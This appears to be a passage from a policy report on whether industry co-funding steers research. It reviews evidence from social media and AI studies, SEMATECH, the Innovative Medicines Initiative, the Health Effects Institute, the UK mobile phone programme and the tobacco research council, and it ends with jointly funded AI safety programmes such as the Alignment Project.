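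They found such ties for 49% of the articles, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points, but only 20% of the articles contained any sign of them. Past collaboration was the most common tie, followed by funding, so the 49% is not the share of research that companies paid for.

An article counted if even one author had a company tie, so the figure sounds more dramatic than it is. Only 21% of the authors had a tie, but if ties were spread at random, a three-author article would still have a 51% chance of including at least one tied author. In fact, the most connected 10% of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration, and authors with six or more articles in these journals almost always had a tie.

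Public records miss a great deal of industry funding. For journal editors whose CVs were available, public data revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them. About a third of the articles with an academic editor had an editor with a recent industry tie. Editors help decide which research appears in leading journals, so a company's choice of whom to fund could affect researchers who have no connection with it. The study did not test whether editors with industry ties favoured any topic.

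To compare topics, Bak-Coleman and colleagues grouped the articles by shared references, which produced five clusters of 31 to 82 articles. Industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, much of which consisted of experiments with false news headlines. They were unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, or how information spreads through a network. In research on mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis, ties were about as common as in the whole sample.

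This pattern fits the idea that companies prefer research on users to research on their products. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether industry ties changed what scientists studied or whether companies supported scientists who already had suitable interests. Industry ties might also be a result of scientists becoming well known rather than a cause. Team size could explain some of the pattern, because articles with more authors are more likely to include someone with a tie.

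The same kind of data could support a better test. The researchers recorded the years in which each author had a tie, so it should be possible to compare what authors published before and after their first tie. Steering would be the more likely explanation if authors moved towards studying misinformation sharing after that tie while similar authors without ties did not, and selection would be more likely if they had been studying it all along.

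### What citations add

Funding can also influence researchers who never receive it, because they read and build on the work it pays for. In the social media study, articles with industry ties received about twice as much attention as the others, including more academic citations and mentions in policy documents. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) used acknowledgements to identify who had funded papers at ten leading AI conferences. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, the median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or charitable funding and 10 for papers that acknowledged no funding.

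These figures may be partly to industry's credit, because companies pay for datasets and software that many other researchers use, and papers that introduce such tools are cited for years. Companies may also choose researchers who are already prominent, which would be another selection effect. In any case, funding source is a poor predictor of citations. Gnewuch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.133, which explains less than 2% of the variation in citations (the square of the correlation), not 13.3% as they interpret it.

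The paper also describes company-funded research as increasingly insular, because it cites other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than the average for all types of funding. Yet papers with other funding, and papers with none, favoured their own kind even more strongly. Company-funded papers also cited slightly newer work, averaging 4.8 years old compared with 5.0 for work cited by unfunded papers. These findings do not suggest that company-funded AI research is cut off from other research. The large gap in citations is more important, because a widely cited paper can draw other researchers to its topic.

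### Tests for alignment funding

A lottery would be the clearest test of whether funding steers research. A fund could select the proposals it considers good enough, draw lots among those of similar quality, and track what winners and losers publish over about five years. To separate the effect of company money from the effect of any grant, it would also need to randomly assign some winners to purely public grants and others to grants partly funded by a company. A single fund might award too few grants to detect anything but a large difference, so several funds would probably have to combine their results.

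A lottery among applicants would miss any influence the call had on everyone who applied, so the fund would also need to follow similar researchers who did not apply. It could also ask applicants what they had planned to work on before they heard about the call, which would help with the problem of unpublished plans in the Swedish study.

A fund could test whether its selection process favours industry priorities if it kept all proposals, including rejected ones, and the quality scores that independent reviewers gave them. If proposals on two topics receive similar scores, but those on the topic that companies prefer win much more often, the people who make the final decisions are favouring that topic. The fund could check this without waiting for anyone to publish.

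Under a matching requirement, much of the selection happens before anyone applies, so the public funder would see only proposals that already had a company as a partner. To learn which projects were missing, it would have to ask researchers what they had offered to companies without success and what they had not thought worth offering.

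## Programmes in other fields that required an industry match

Several governments have required an industry match in fields such as microchips and medicine, and some of these programmes ran long enough to produce evaluations, audits and public disputes. The programmes differ in who paid the match, what it consisted of and who chose the topics.

| Programme | Who paid the match | Main form | Who proposed the topics |
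|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH (US) | Chip companies | Cash dues, plus staff on loan | Member companies |
| Innovative Medicines Initiative (EU) | Mostly drug companies | Staff, equipment and materials | Mostly companies |
| Partner-matched grants (Canada) | A company found by the researcher | Cash and in-kind support | The researcher, with the company |
| National Science Foundation cost sharing (US) | Usually the university | University money, staff time and equipment | The researcher |

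### SEMATECH

In 1987, 14 American chip companies that were losing ground to Japanese rivals formed SEMATECH, a research consortium to improve chip manufacturing. Each member had to contribute 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The US Defense Department matched these dues with up to $100 million a year, just under half of the consortium's budget. Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff.

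The limits on dues favoured big companies. A company with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5% of its sales, while one with sales of $50 million paid 2%. Executives at smaller firms said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers.

*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) considers two ways consortium membership could affect a company's research spending. Companies tend to underfund research that their rivals can copy, so members might spend more if the consortium required everyone to pay. Or they might spend less by sharing work that each would otherwise have done separately.

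Irwin and Klenow's data covered 71 companies, including six SEMATECH members, from 1970 to 1993. After the consortium opened, members' research spending rose from 10.5% of sales to 11.4%, but non-members' rose from 7.4% to 11.3%. New companies with large research budgets could explain part of the non-members' increase. Irwin and Klenow therefore compared each company with its own past, and adjusted for its age, its previous year's spending and changes across the industry. They estimated that SEMATECH reduced members' total research spending, including dues, by about 1.4% of sales, or $300 million a year.

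The government put in about $100 million a year and SEMATECH's members spent $300 million less, so total spending on research fell by about $200 million. That would be a bad result for an ordinary subsidy, but Irwin and Klenow think SEMATECH largely let members share research they would otherwise have duplicated, which would make the fall in spending a gain in efficiency. For example, if 14 companies each planned to spend $1 million testing the same machine and shared one test instead, spending would fall by $13 million and every company would still learn what it wanted to know.

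Their model implies that the shared research did not have to be very useful to any one member. If 14 equal members each pay 1% of sales and the government doubles the money, the pool equals 28% of one member's sales. A member that pays these dues and reduces its total research spending by 1.4% of sales must have cut its own research by 2.4% of sales. It would not fall behind if each dollar in the pool replaced about 9 cents of its own research (2.4 divided by 28). At that rate, the pool without the government's half would still have replaced research worth 1.2% of sales, slightly more than the dues.

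Irwin and Klenow argue that sharing research gives no reason for a subsidy, because companies that save money by cooperating should do so without one. Later events partly support them. *SEMATECH Revisited*, by Flamm and Wang, reports that members paid more after government funding ended in 1996 than they had before, so by then they evidently thought the research was worth its full cost. But they might still have needed public money to start cooperating in 1987, when nobody knew whether the consortium would work.

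Flamm and Wang also dispute the argument itself. Two companies that share the early stages of a project may each find it worthwhile to continue to a final stage that neither could have afforded alone, so sharing can increase private research. Even when no rival can copy an invention, its inventor may be unable to charge each customer what it is worth to them, which leaves some public value that a subsidy could pay for.

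The estimate of $300 million is also shaky. Flamm and Wang found that 12 of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making chips and that another ten only designed them. They could not reproduce many of the published results, even with the original data. In one version that counted all companies equally, the published fall of 1.04 percentage points should have been 0.01. A version that weighted companies by assets still showed a fall of about 1.5 points. When Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years, the margins of error became very large. They concluded that SEMATECH seemed to have reduced members' spending somewhat, but had little confidence in that result.

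### How SEMATECH's agenda changed

SEMATECH began by buying chip-making equipment, experimenting with it and passing what it learned to members. By 1991, about $130 million of its $233 million budget went to projects with equipment companies, up from under $30 million two years earlier. Three members left in 1992 and 1993. They complained that the consortium had stopped concentrating on processes for making more advanced chips and was giving cash to equipment companies instead.

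Rival chipmakers probably found it easier to agree on better equipment, which they all had to buy, than on production methods that could give one of them an advantage. The shift also spread the benefits more widely, because equipment makers could sell the improved machines to companies outside the consortium. At first they had to wait a year before doing so. SEMATECH suspended that rule in late 1991, although members could still get new machines six to nine months before other companies.

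Companies themselves chose this agenda shift towards research with wider benefits, although the main beneficiaries were still in the chip industry. It is unclear whether the shift increased the suppliers' own research. Flamm and Wang generally found a small increase among suppliers that cooperated with SEMATECH, but it could easily have been due to chance.

AI developers have similar common interests. Each needs ways to test its models for hidden aims, and one shared test could replace several private ones. A government that measured success by how much companies spent on safety would then see that spending fall and might wrongly conclude that the programme had failed. In alignment, however, some duplication is useful, because teams that build separate tests can catch each other's mistakes.

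### The Innovative Medicines Initiative

The Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI) began in 2008 as a partnership between the European Union and EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association. Large drug companies received no public money and paid for their own part in each project. EU money paid for the universities, small companies and other organisations that worked with them. Industry had to match the EU's contribution across the whole programme, but not in every project.

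The second phase, IMI2, issued calls for proposals between 2014 and 2020. The European Commission's *Interim evaluation of the Innovative Health Initiative (IHI)* (2024), prepared by the consultancy Prognos, covers both IMI2 and IMI's successor. The EU committed €1,452 million to IMI2 projects, EFPIA's companies contributed €1,300 million, and other partners, such as charities and companies from other industries, added €203 million. About 88% of the contributions from companies and other partners were in kind.

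Companies also had the main role in choosing topics. In 16 of the 23 calls, a group of companies first agreed to support a topic, and universities and others then competed to join them. Companies drafted the topics, and the European Commission, national representatives and a scientific committee commented on the drafts. Researchers who wanted EU money from these calls therefore had to choose among problems that companies had already agreed to work on.

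### How much of the industry money was new

The evaluation reports that companies and other partners contributed about €1.04 for every euro of EU money in IMI2, and treats this as a measure of additionality. But Prognos points out that the programme's rules determined the ratio. A company could meet the requirement with the salaries of scientists it already employed, so the figure shows that partners followed the rules but not that they did more research. Individual projects could differ from the average. An earlier evaluation of nine completed IMI projects found that industry had put in €1.64 for every euro from the EU (Research Professional News, 2016).

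A statement by EFPIA gives reason to doubt that all the work was new. *More private than public* (2020), a critique by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group Global Health Advocates, quotes EFPIA as saying that IMI offered large savings in some cases because its projects "replicate work that individual companies would have had to do anyway". The campaigners take this as an admission that public money supported research that didn't need it.

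The statement also fits the sharing that Irwin and Klenow describe. On average, about six EFPIA companies took part in each IMI2 project. If all six would otherwise have done the same work separately, one joint project saved most of that cost. The companies kept the saving, and nobody seems to have checked whether they spent it on other research.

Auditors could not settle this question either. EFPIA has said that companies declare their contributions each year, external auditors certify them, and IMI's office checks the declarations and can audit a company's valuation method. EFPIA had earlier argued, in reply to critics, that the role of the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, was to check how IMI distributed public money, not to audit companies that received none. The Court's later work covers all of the EU's joint research partnerships with industry. According to IEU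 Monitoring (2024), the Court found in 2024 that some private partners had contributed less than agreed and that errors in declaring staff and equipment costs persisted. That summary does not name IMI among the partnerships at fault.

### Did IMI follow companies' interests?

The campaigners compared IMI's projects with a 2013 World Health Organization list of 25 priority areas for research on medicines. They searched project descriptions and found 17 projects on Alzheimer's disease, 12 on diabetes and 10 on cancer. Drug companies already invested heavily in all three areas. Seven areas had no projects, including newborn health and severe bleeding after childbirth. HIV and malaria each had at most one project, which was only loosely connected to the disease.

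Keyword searches are a crude test. The search returned no results for ischaemic heart disease because the exact phrase did not appear, although IMI listed three projects on cardiovascular disease. Alzheimer's, diabetes and cancer were also on the WHO list, so IMI's choices did match public priorities, but mainly the profitable ones.

IMI2's spending gives a different impression from the number of projects. According to the European Commission's evaluation, infection control received 36% of project spending, compared with 10% for neurodegenerative diseases such as Alzheimer's, 7% for diabetes and metabolic disorders, and 6% for cancer. Infection control includes antibiotic resistance, where low profits have discouraged companies from investing. The two sets of figures cover different periods, and the evaluation includes COVID-19 projects that began after the campaigners' count.

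Much of the infection spending came in response to emergencies. Ebola was not in IMI's original research agenda, and work on it began after the European Commission asked for help during the 2014 outbreak. Corporate Europe Observatory also cites minutes from March 2018 according to which the Commission proposed epidemic preparedness as a "regulatory topic" and industry rejected it. The public side therefore could not always get a topic accepted, even though it had as many seats on IMI's board as industry. But a regulatory topic is narrower than a research programme on epidemics, so companies may not have opposed all such research.

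When the campaigners asked IMI about the missing diseases, its office replied that its task was to improve Europeans' health and that it tried not to duplicate other EU programmes, including one for clinical trials with developing countries. The campaigners answered that HIV was spreading in parts of Europe and that IMI's legal mandate was not limited to European diseases.

EFPIA called the critique biased and listed what IMI had produced, including 35 validated drug targets, 136 validated biomarkers (measurable signs of disease or of a drug's effect) and eight new clinical trial networks. The projects seem to have done useful work, but these results do not show that companies would not have done this work without IMI, or that other topics would have benefited patients less. EFPIA had addressed the choice of topics more directly in an earlier reply, saying that IMI's agenda followed the WHO's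 priorities. Corporate Europe Observatory changed the subtitle of its Ebola section after exchanging letters with IMI.

Part of the dispute is about what IMI was for. The campaigners judge it by whether it filled gaps the market had left. But IMI also aimed to make European drug companies more competitive, and the European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025) describes such partnerships as set up to "foster marketable innovation". If that is the main goal, the programme should produce research on topics that interest companies. An alignment programme with both goals would invite the same argument, so it would help to decide in advance how much of the budget should go to work that companies would not choose.

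IMI's successor, the Innovative Health Initiative, lets anyone suggest topics through a website and has added makers of medical devices and other health technology as partners. It requires participants to cover at least 45% of total project costs. According to the evaluation, this requirement could be an obstacle in open calls, where applicants have three months to find partners willing to contribute enough.

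### Partner-matched grants in Canada

In Canada, researchers looked for their own industry partners. The Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, a federal funder, ran a scheme in which a professor proposed a project and a company shared the cost. Researchers were also asked to bring in money from partners under other federal programmes.

For Canada's 2017 review of federal support for fundamental science, an independent panel led by David Naylor, a former president of the University of Toronto, examined how such programmes fitted into the whole research budget. It concluded that too much new money had gone to government priorities and work with partners. Funding for projects that researchers chose themselves had not kept up with the number of researchers, and the panel asked for a large increase.

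An evaluation of individual grants would miss this agenda shift. Every matched grant could bring in new company money and support a project the professor wanted to do, while the country's research as a whole still moved towards topics that attract partners. The panel relied mainly on budget trends and researchers' views, so its evidence is stronger on where the money went than on how individual scientists changed their work.

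The government's 2018 budget substantially increased funding for researcher-led science, though by less than the panel had recommended. In 2019 the council replaced several of its partnership schemes with a new one called Alliance. Partners can be charities and public bodies as well as companies, and the council can pay the full cost of some projects on public problems. Researchers can therefore work with a partner that has useful knowledge but no money. It is unclear how much of this change was due to the review.

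### Cost sharing at the National Science Foundation

At the NSF, the match usually came from the university that applied for a grant. Before the programme-specific requirements ended in 2004, universities had to document their contributions, which took time and led to problems in audits. The requirements also favoured wealthy universities, because smaller institutions, including many that mainly serve minority students, had less money to offer and could be deterred from applying even when their research was good.

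The National Science Board later wanted the matching requirement restored in three programmes, and in each of them a partner's commitment was part of the purpose. One builds up research in states that receive little federal research money, and its match comes largely from the state. Another funds large engineering centres at universities. The third supports centres whose member companies pay fees and help choose the projects, so of the three its match is most like the industry contributions at SEMATECH.

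The Board's evidence came largely from the experience of universities, companies and NSF staff. It is stronger on who had trouble paying than on whether cost sharing produced more research. Similarly, SEMATECH's dues were hardest on small chipmakers, and a rule requiring a company partner is hardest on researchers whose subject interests no company.

### Cash and in-kind matches

Cash contributions are easier to redirect than in-kind ones. SEMATECH was able to move about $100 million a year towards equipment suppliers within two years partly because its members paid dues into a common budget. A drug company in an IMI project can contribute only the laboratories and staff it has, and it is likely to offer them for work close to its existing research. In-kind matching therefore gives companies more influence over research topics than cash matching does, even if they do not seek it.

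Cash is also easier to verify. An auditor can check that a company paid 1% of its sales, while the value of a scientist's time or a piece of equipment depends on the company's own records. But a verified payment may not increase a company's total research spending. When Irwin and Klenow asked SEMATECH's current and former members how joining had affected their research spending, only five of the 14 replied. Three said it had made no difference, so their dues came out of an unchanged research budget, and two said it had let them spend less.

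In-kind contributions are most valuable when money cannot buy a substitute, as with a drug company's unpublished data or access to an AI company's own models. If a funder accepts these contributions without counting them towards the match, companies have less reason to overstate their value, and the funder does not have to choose projects to suit what companies offer.

### Who chooses the topics

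Companies can write the topics, as they did in most IMI2 calls, or decide whether to support a topic a researcher proposes, as in Canada. The second arrangement leaves more room for ideas that companies have not thought of, but a professor who needs a partner will probably still shape the proposal to attract one.

IMI published its topics, which let the campaigners compare them with the WHO's list. But when researchers approach companies privately, there is usually no record of the proposals the companies turned down, so critics have less evidence even if the influence is just as strong.

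The effect of a match also depends on whether it applies to each project or to the whole programme. IMI2 balanced public and private money only across the programme, so a project with little industry support could go ahead if companies contributed more elsewhere. When each project needs its own match, companies can veto any topic by declining to fund it. An alignment fund that needed a match could apply it across the whole programme. Companies' contributions to practical work on current models could then match public money spent on theory that no company wanted to support.

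The programme-wide rule protects such work only if someone other than the companies can add it to the research agenda. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US government and the motor industry, goes further by limiting both funders' influence over its research decisions.

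## Research on a product's risks paid for jointly by government and its makers

Companies usually help pay for research because they hope to use the results. Makers of cars and mobile phones have also helped pay for research into whether their own products harm people, even though a bad result could cost them money. Alignment research is more like these cases than like research on better chips or drugs, because a study that finds hidden aims in a company's model could delay a launch, put off customers or lead to regulation.

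In the simple model of matching, a study of a product's risks can have negative private value. A company that expects to lose more from the findings than it gains would not pay any share of the cost, and would prefer no study even if the government paid for everything. If the company does contribute, it has a reason to influence the findings as well as the topic.

### The Health Effects Institute

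In the late 1970s, American car makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagreed bitterly about emissions standards and the science behind them. In 1977 Congress told the EPA to ban any new vehicle or part that threatened public health, and required the industry to prove that its products did not. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) describes how an executive at the engine maker Cummins and an EPA official persuaded both sides to pay for an independent research body, the Health Effects Institute (HEI).

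The law gave companies a reason to fund research whose findings might hurt them. They needed evidence that their products were safe, and the EPA did not trust evidence from the industry, so research that the companies controlled would have been of little use to them.

The EPA and the vehicle industry each paid about $3 million a year into the core budget of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) during its first two decades. HEI's research committee and staff ask the sponsors what they need to know, then draw up a set of projects and invite applications. Outside experts and the committee assess the proposals, and HEI's board makes the final choice. Sponsors can therefore suggest topics but cannot pick researchers. Under its contract with each team, HEI can shape the work and audit its quality along the way.

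The EPA's administrator and the industry must both approve the board's members, and the board then appoints the committees. The first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor. No current employee of a sponsor may sit on the board or the committees. Since either side can reject a candidate, neither can fill the board with allies, though this veto could also exclude good scientists whose views one sponsor dislikes.

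A review committee that had no part in the study examines the finished work. Greenbaum (2012), then HEI's president, told Congress in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions* that at least two statisticians take part in each review and that HEI's contracts entitle it to the underlying data. HEI publishes the researchers' report with the committee's commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses. HEI publishes all results, whether or not they show harm, and takes no position on policy.

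### The Six Cities reanalysis

Two large American studies, the Harvard Six Cities Study and one by the American Cancer Society, followed people for years and found death rates 17% to 26% higher in places with more fine-particle pollution. The EPA relied on them when it set new air standards in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress questioned whether the studies were reliable, and HEI organised an independent reanalysis.

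In *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000), Krewski, Burnett and colleagues checked a sample of the original data and tried to reproduce the published numbers, then tested whether the results held up under other statistical models. The reanalysis confirmed the original findings, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). The reanalysis also linked deaths to sulphur dioxide and found that pollution was less dangerous for better-educated people.

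This result went against the interests of the vehicle makers that paid half of HEI's core budget, so it is good evidence that they did not control the institute. But it suited the EPA, which paid the other half and had already based its standards on the two studies. Any conclusion would have pleased one sponsor, so the case provides little evidence about whether HEI could publish a finding that both disliked. An alignment fund might have to publish such findings, because a government that wants its economy to benefit from AI may hope for reassuring results as much as the companies do.

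Sponsors can also influence which studies are reanalyzed. They are unlikely to request a reanalysis of research that reassures them, so unwelcome findings could attract more doubt even if every reanalysis is honest. In this case, the extra scrutiny strengthened the evidence.

### Criticism and current funding

The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed HEI in 1993 and praised the quality of its research, but found that it was not relevant or timely enough. It advised HEI to improve its relationship with its sponsors and diversify its research. HEI then expanded its board and began to study pollution from sources other than vehicles. The review suggests that a programme that shields its scientists too much from sponsors can leave them out of touch with the decisions their work is meant to inform.

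Much of the favourable evidence about HEI comes from people connected to it. Greenbaum ran the institute, and Terry Keating, who wrote the account of HEI in the workshop report, worked for the EPA. The reanalysis is more persuasive than their descriptions because the industry had reason to want a different result.

HEI's budget hardly grew in its first 20 years, partly because the original agreement had no provision for increasing it. Equal funding can also magnify cuts, because if both sides insist on it, the institute loses $2 million when a sponsor cuts its payment by $1 million. The Academy recommended relaxing the requirement, but the institute's *HEI Sponsors* page still describes balanced funding from the EPA and vehicle makers as typical.

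In 2025 the Trump administration halted most funding for the EPA's Office of Research and Development, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Trump Administration Cuts Funding for EPA Office of Research and Development* (2025). That office was one of HEI's sponsors within the agency. HEI still received a new grant in September 2025 from another sponsor, the EPA's Office of Air and Radiation. HigherGov, a private website that publishes federal grant records, lists the grant as $15 million over five years, or $3 million a year. That is the same annual amount as in HEI's early years, although American prices have roughly quadrupled since 1980.

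The grant record lists both clean air and "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs" among the EPA's funding goals. HEI's structure relies on sponsors with different interests, so it would offer less protection if the government came to share the industry's aims.

The industry funding comes from more sources. HEI's 2025 report lists 19 vehicle and engine makers as sponsors of its research programme, with ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute among its other supporters. If the vehicle industry still matches the EPA's contribution, each company pays about $160,000 a year on average, so no single company could do much damage by leaving. An alignment fund that got most of its private money from two or three AI companies would be more vulnerable to a withdrawal.

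### The British mobile phone programme

In 2000 an expert group chaired by Sir William Stewart advised the British government to set up a research programme on mobile phones and health, with the phone companies paying part of the cost. The Mobile Telecommunications and Health Research (MTHR) Programme ran from 2001 to 2012 and supported 31 projects with about £13.6 million. Government and industry paid roughly equal shares of its £12 million core budget, according to the programme's *Mobile Telecommunications and Health Research Programme Report 2012* (2013).

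An independent committee set the priorities, chose the projects and monitored them. It included members of Stewart's group, other specialists and a representative of the World Health Organization. The committee built on questions that Stewart's group had published before the programme existed, whereas HEI begins by asking its sponsors what they need. That gave the companies less opportunity to influence the agenda. However, government departments and private companies also contributed about £1.6 million for work outside the committee's original priorities, so a sponsor could still add a topic by paying extra.

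Competition was strong at first. The committee funded only 16 of the 82 outline proposals it received in its first call, as the MTHR Programme's *Mobile Telecommunications and Health Research Programme Report 2007* (2007) records. It also set strict rules for experiments on volunteers, because it thought poor design had made earlier results unreliable:

- Each volunteer had to experience a realistic phone signal, a constant radio signal and a sham with almost no signal, in random order.
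- Neither the volunteer nor the researcher could know which one was on.
- Studies of phone signals had to use the same device, a modified phone held against the head.
- Studies had to include enough people to detect a meaningful effect.

These rules left researchers and funders with fewer ways to tilt a result.

The projects covered brain cancer, leukaemia, brain function, effects on cells, people who felt ill near phone signals, and the radios used by the emergency services. The programme found no evidence that radio signals from phones or their masts harm health. One study compared almost 1,400 young children who had cancer with about four times as many who did not, and found no link between cancer and how close the mother had lived to a phone mast during pregnancy. Another found no overall link between phone use and leukaemia. It found a hint of higher risk for one type of leukaemia after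 more than 15 years of use, but this was not statistically significant and the committee thought it was probably not real. The programme also helped set up a larger study that would follow phone users for many years to look for long-term effects.

These findings suited the phone companies and probably the government, which had raised £22.5 billion by auctioning mobile licences in 2000. The programme confirmed that using a phone impairs driving, but this was already well established. It never had to announce a major finding that its funders would dislike, so it did not face a test like the Six Cities reanalysis. The reasons to trust its results are the committee's independence, the design of the experiments and agreement with research elsewhere, such as a Danish study that also found no increase in leukaemia among phone users.

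The programme also supported the British part of Interphone, an international study of phones and brain tumours in which industry funding was less direct. Two phone industry associations paid the International Union against Cancer, which passed the money to the researchers. The agreements guaranteed the study's scientific independence, and their terms were public, according to the funding statement in *Diagnostic radiological examinations and risk of intracranial tumours in adults*, a paper that uses Interphone data.

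### Do results differ by funder?

*Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects* (Huss, Egger and colleagues, 2006) compared 59 experiments published between 1995 and 2005, grouped by funder. The experiments exposed volunteers to the kind of radiation that phones emit and measured outcomes such as brain activity, hormone levels or performance on mental tests. In the "mixed" group, industry and at least one independent source both paid.

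| | Industry only | Public or charity | Mixed | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of studies | 12 | 11 | 14 | 22 |
| Reported at least one significant effect | 33% | 82% | 71% | 77% |
| Concluded that radiation had no effect | 83% | 45% | 29% | 23% |
| Adequate randomisation | 83% | 64% | 93% | 41% |
| Participants and assessors both blinded | 8% | 27% | 57% | 14% |
| Radiation dose properly assessed | 33% | 36% | 57% | 9% |
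| Adequate statistical analysis | 25% | 27% | 50% | 5% |

The 14 studies with mixed funding did best on all four measures of quality, and their results resembled those of publicly funded studies more than those of studies funded only by industry. This is encouraging for joint funding, but the sample is small.

Huss and colleagues compared each group's odds of reporting an effect, which are the number of studies that reported one divided by the number that did not. Among industry-only studies, 4 reported an effect and 8 did not, while among publicly funded studies, 9 did and 2 did not. The industry odds were therefore 0.11 times the public odds (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.78), and chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Among studies with mixed funding, 10 reported an effect and 4 did not, so their odds were 0.56 times the public odds (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 3.80).

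That second interval is too wide to be of much use. If 82% is the true figure for publicly funded studies, the share of mixed-funded studies reporting an effect could be anywhere from about 26%, which is below the industry-only figure, to 94%. If just one fewer publicly funded study had reported an effect (eight instead of nine), the odds ratio for mixed funding would have been 0.94, almost no difference. The gap between mixed and industry-only studies is also uncertain, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time if funding made no difference.

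The mixed group also does not separate studies chosen by an independent committee from those a company and a university agreed on privately. The comparison therefore cannot show which safeguards improved quality, or whether better researchers found it easier to attract several funders.

A study that reports a significant effect may also be wrong. The median mixed-funded study reported 16 outcomes. If those outcomes were independent and radiation had no effect, the study would still have a 56% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold. Later studies in the British programme used stricter designs and found no effects on brain function, so some of the earlier positive results were probably false alarms. Huss and colleagues say it is unclear which kind of funding produces the most accurate results, and suggest that public funders might favour researchers who expect to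 find harm.

What the studies measured also differed by funding source. None of the 12 industry-only studies tested mental performance, compared with eight of the 14 mixed-funded ones. Five of the industry-only studies measured hormones, and none of the mixed-funded ones did. This could reflect companies' preferences, but research interests may also have changed over time, since the industry-only studies had a median publication year of 1998, compared with 2002 for the mixed and public groups.

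### The tobacco industry's research council

In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer grew, American cigarette companies set up and fully funded a research body that later became the Council for Tobacco Research. A board of outside scientists reviewed ordinary grant applications, and much of the money went to general research on disease that did not test whether smoking was the cause. Industry lawyers also approved "special projects" that bypassed the board, some intended to help the companies in court. The council closed under a 1998 legal settlement with American states, and in 2006 a federal court found that the companies had used it in a long effort to deceive the public about smoking.

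Tobacco companies also promoted research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) give this as an example of industrial distraction.

Like HEI and the British programme, the council had outside scientists, but no public sponsor had a say in choosing them, and the council's lawyers could fund projects without the scientists' approval. An alignment fund could have the same weakness if an independent panel chose its main grants while companies chose other projects under the fund's name. Requiring the panel to approve every project would prevent this.

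### When companies control access

Researchers can measure air pollution without a car maker's permission, and the British committee could have a commercial phone modified for its experiments. But a company that keeps its AI model on its own computers can decide who studies the model, what they can examine and when access ends. A panel could still choose projects under HEI's system, but the company could block a chosen project by refusing access.

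In social media research, for example, Meta had to approve every experimental design when academics worked with it to study its effects on the 2020 US election. The project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content on its platforms during the study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution. The academics had registered their plans in advance, but this could not reveal a change they did not know about.

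In another Meta project, researchers waited almost two years for data. After publishing several papers, they discovered that the data was missing nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that the omission was deliberate. Even an honest mistake can mislead researchers who have no other source to check the data against.

The British programme's standard phone suggests a partial solution. An AI company could give every funded team the same fixed version of a model and keep a copy for later checks. Without that copy, nobody could repeat an experiment after the company updated or retired the model. The Six Cities reanalysis was possible only because the original data still existed and the new team could examine it. Reviewers of AI research would need access to the model as well as the researchers' data.

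A company also has less chance to veto projects it dislikes if it agrees to give every winner access before the panel chooses among them. The agreement could bar the company from withdrawing access because of a result, and the fund could publish the terms, as Interphone did. Researchers who hope to study the company's next model would still have a reason to avoid upsetting it.

HEI's rule that it publishes everything needs some adjustment for AI, because a paper that explains how to get around a model's safeguards could help people misuse it. A company may have good reason to ask for a delay while it fixes the problem. If the fund's reviewers decide how long the delay lasts, the company cannot use security as an excuse to suppress an embarrassing result.

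Models that anyone can download avoid many of these problems, since a company cannot withdraw a copy that researchers already have. But findings from these models may not apply to the more advanced ones that companies keep to themselves, and researchers cannot tell from a downloadable model how its developer trained it.

A fund that depends on voluntary access has little leverage if a company refuses. Car makers accepted HEI's independence after Congress made them responsible for proving their vehicles were safe. A similar duty on AI companies would give them a reason to open their models to researchers they do not control.

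## How jointly funded AI safety programmes work

Companies contribute to the main AI safety programmes by putting money or computing credits into a shared fund, or by promising them alongside public money. None of these programmes requires applicants to find a company to pay part of the cost. The table compares six programmes. It includes the AI Safety Fund, which has no public money, and Nvidia's computing pledge, which Nvidia announced without a public contribution, because both show what companies offer when no government pays a share.

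| Programme | Who pays | Private contribution | Who chooses projects | Who owns or publishes the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | Governments, companies, charities, investors | Cash and computing credits | Independent panel and selection board; funders may add their own scores | Recipient owns them; the fund gets a licence; publication terms vary |
| Fairness in AI (US) | National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon | Cash | NSF | Usual NSF terms |
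| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | NSF and Open Philanthropy | Cash | NSF | Usual NSF terms |
| AI Safety Fund | Four AI companies and several donors | Cash | Independent administrator | Results are public |
| AI Biosecurity Lab (UK) | British government, OpenAI, Anthropic | Credits, model access, technical support | Not announced | Not announced |
| Nvidia's UK pledge | Nvidia | Computing power | Not announced | Not announced |

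### How the Alignment Project chooses

The Alignment Project pays 100% of a project's eligible costs, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*. Applicants may bring money from elsewhere if they declare it, but it gives them no formal advantage.

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, as the institute reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff assessed short proposals for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the strength of the team. The 101 shortlisted applicants then each spent three or four weeks improving their proposal with a "research sponsor" from the institute. Expert reviewers and a board assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants.

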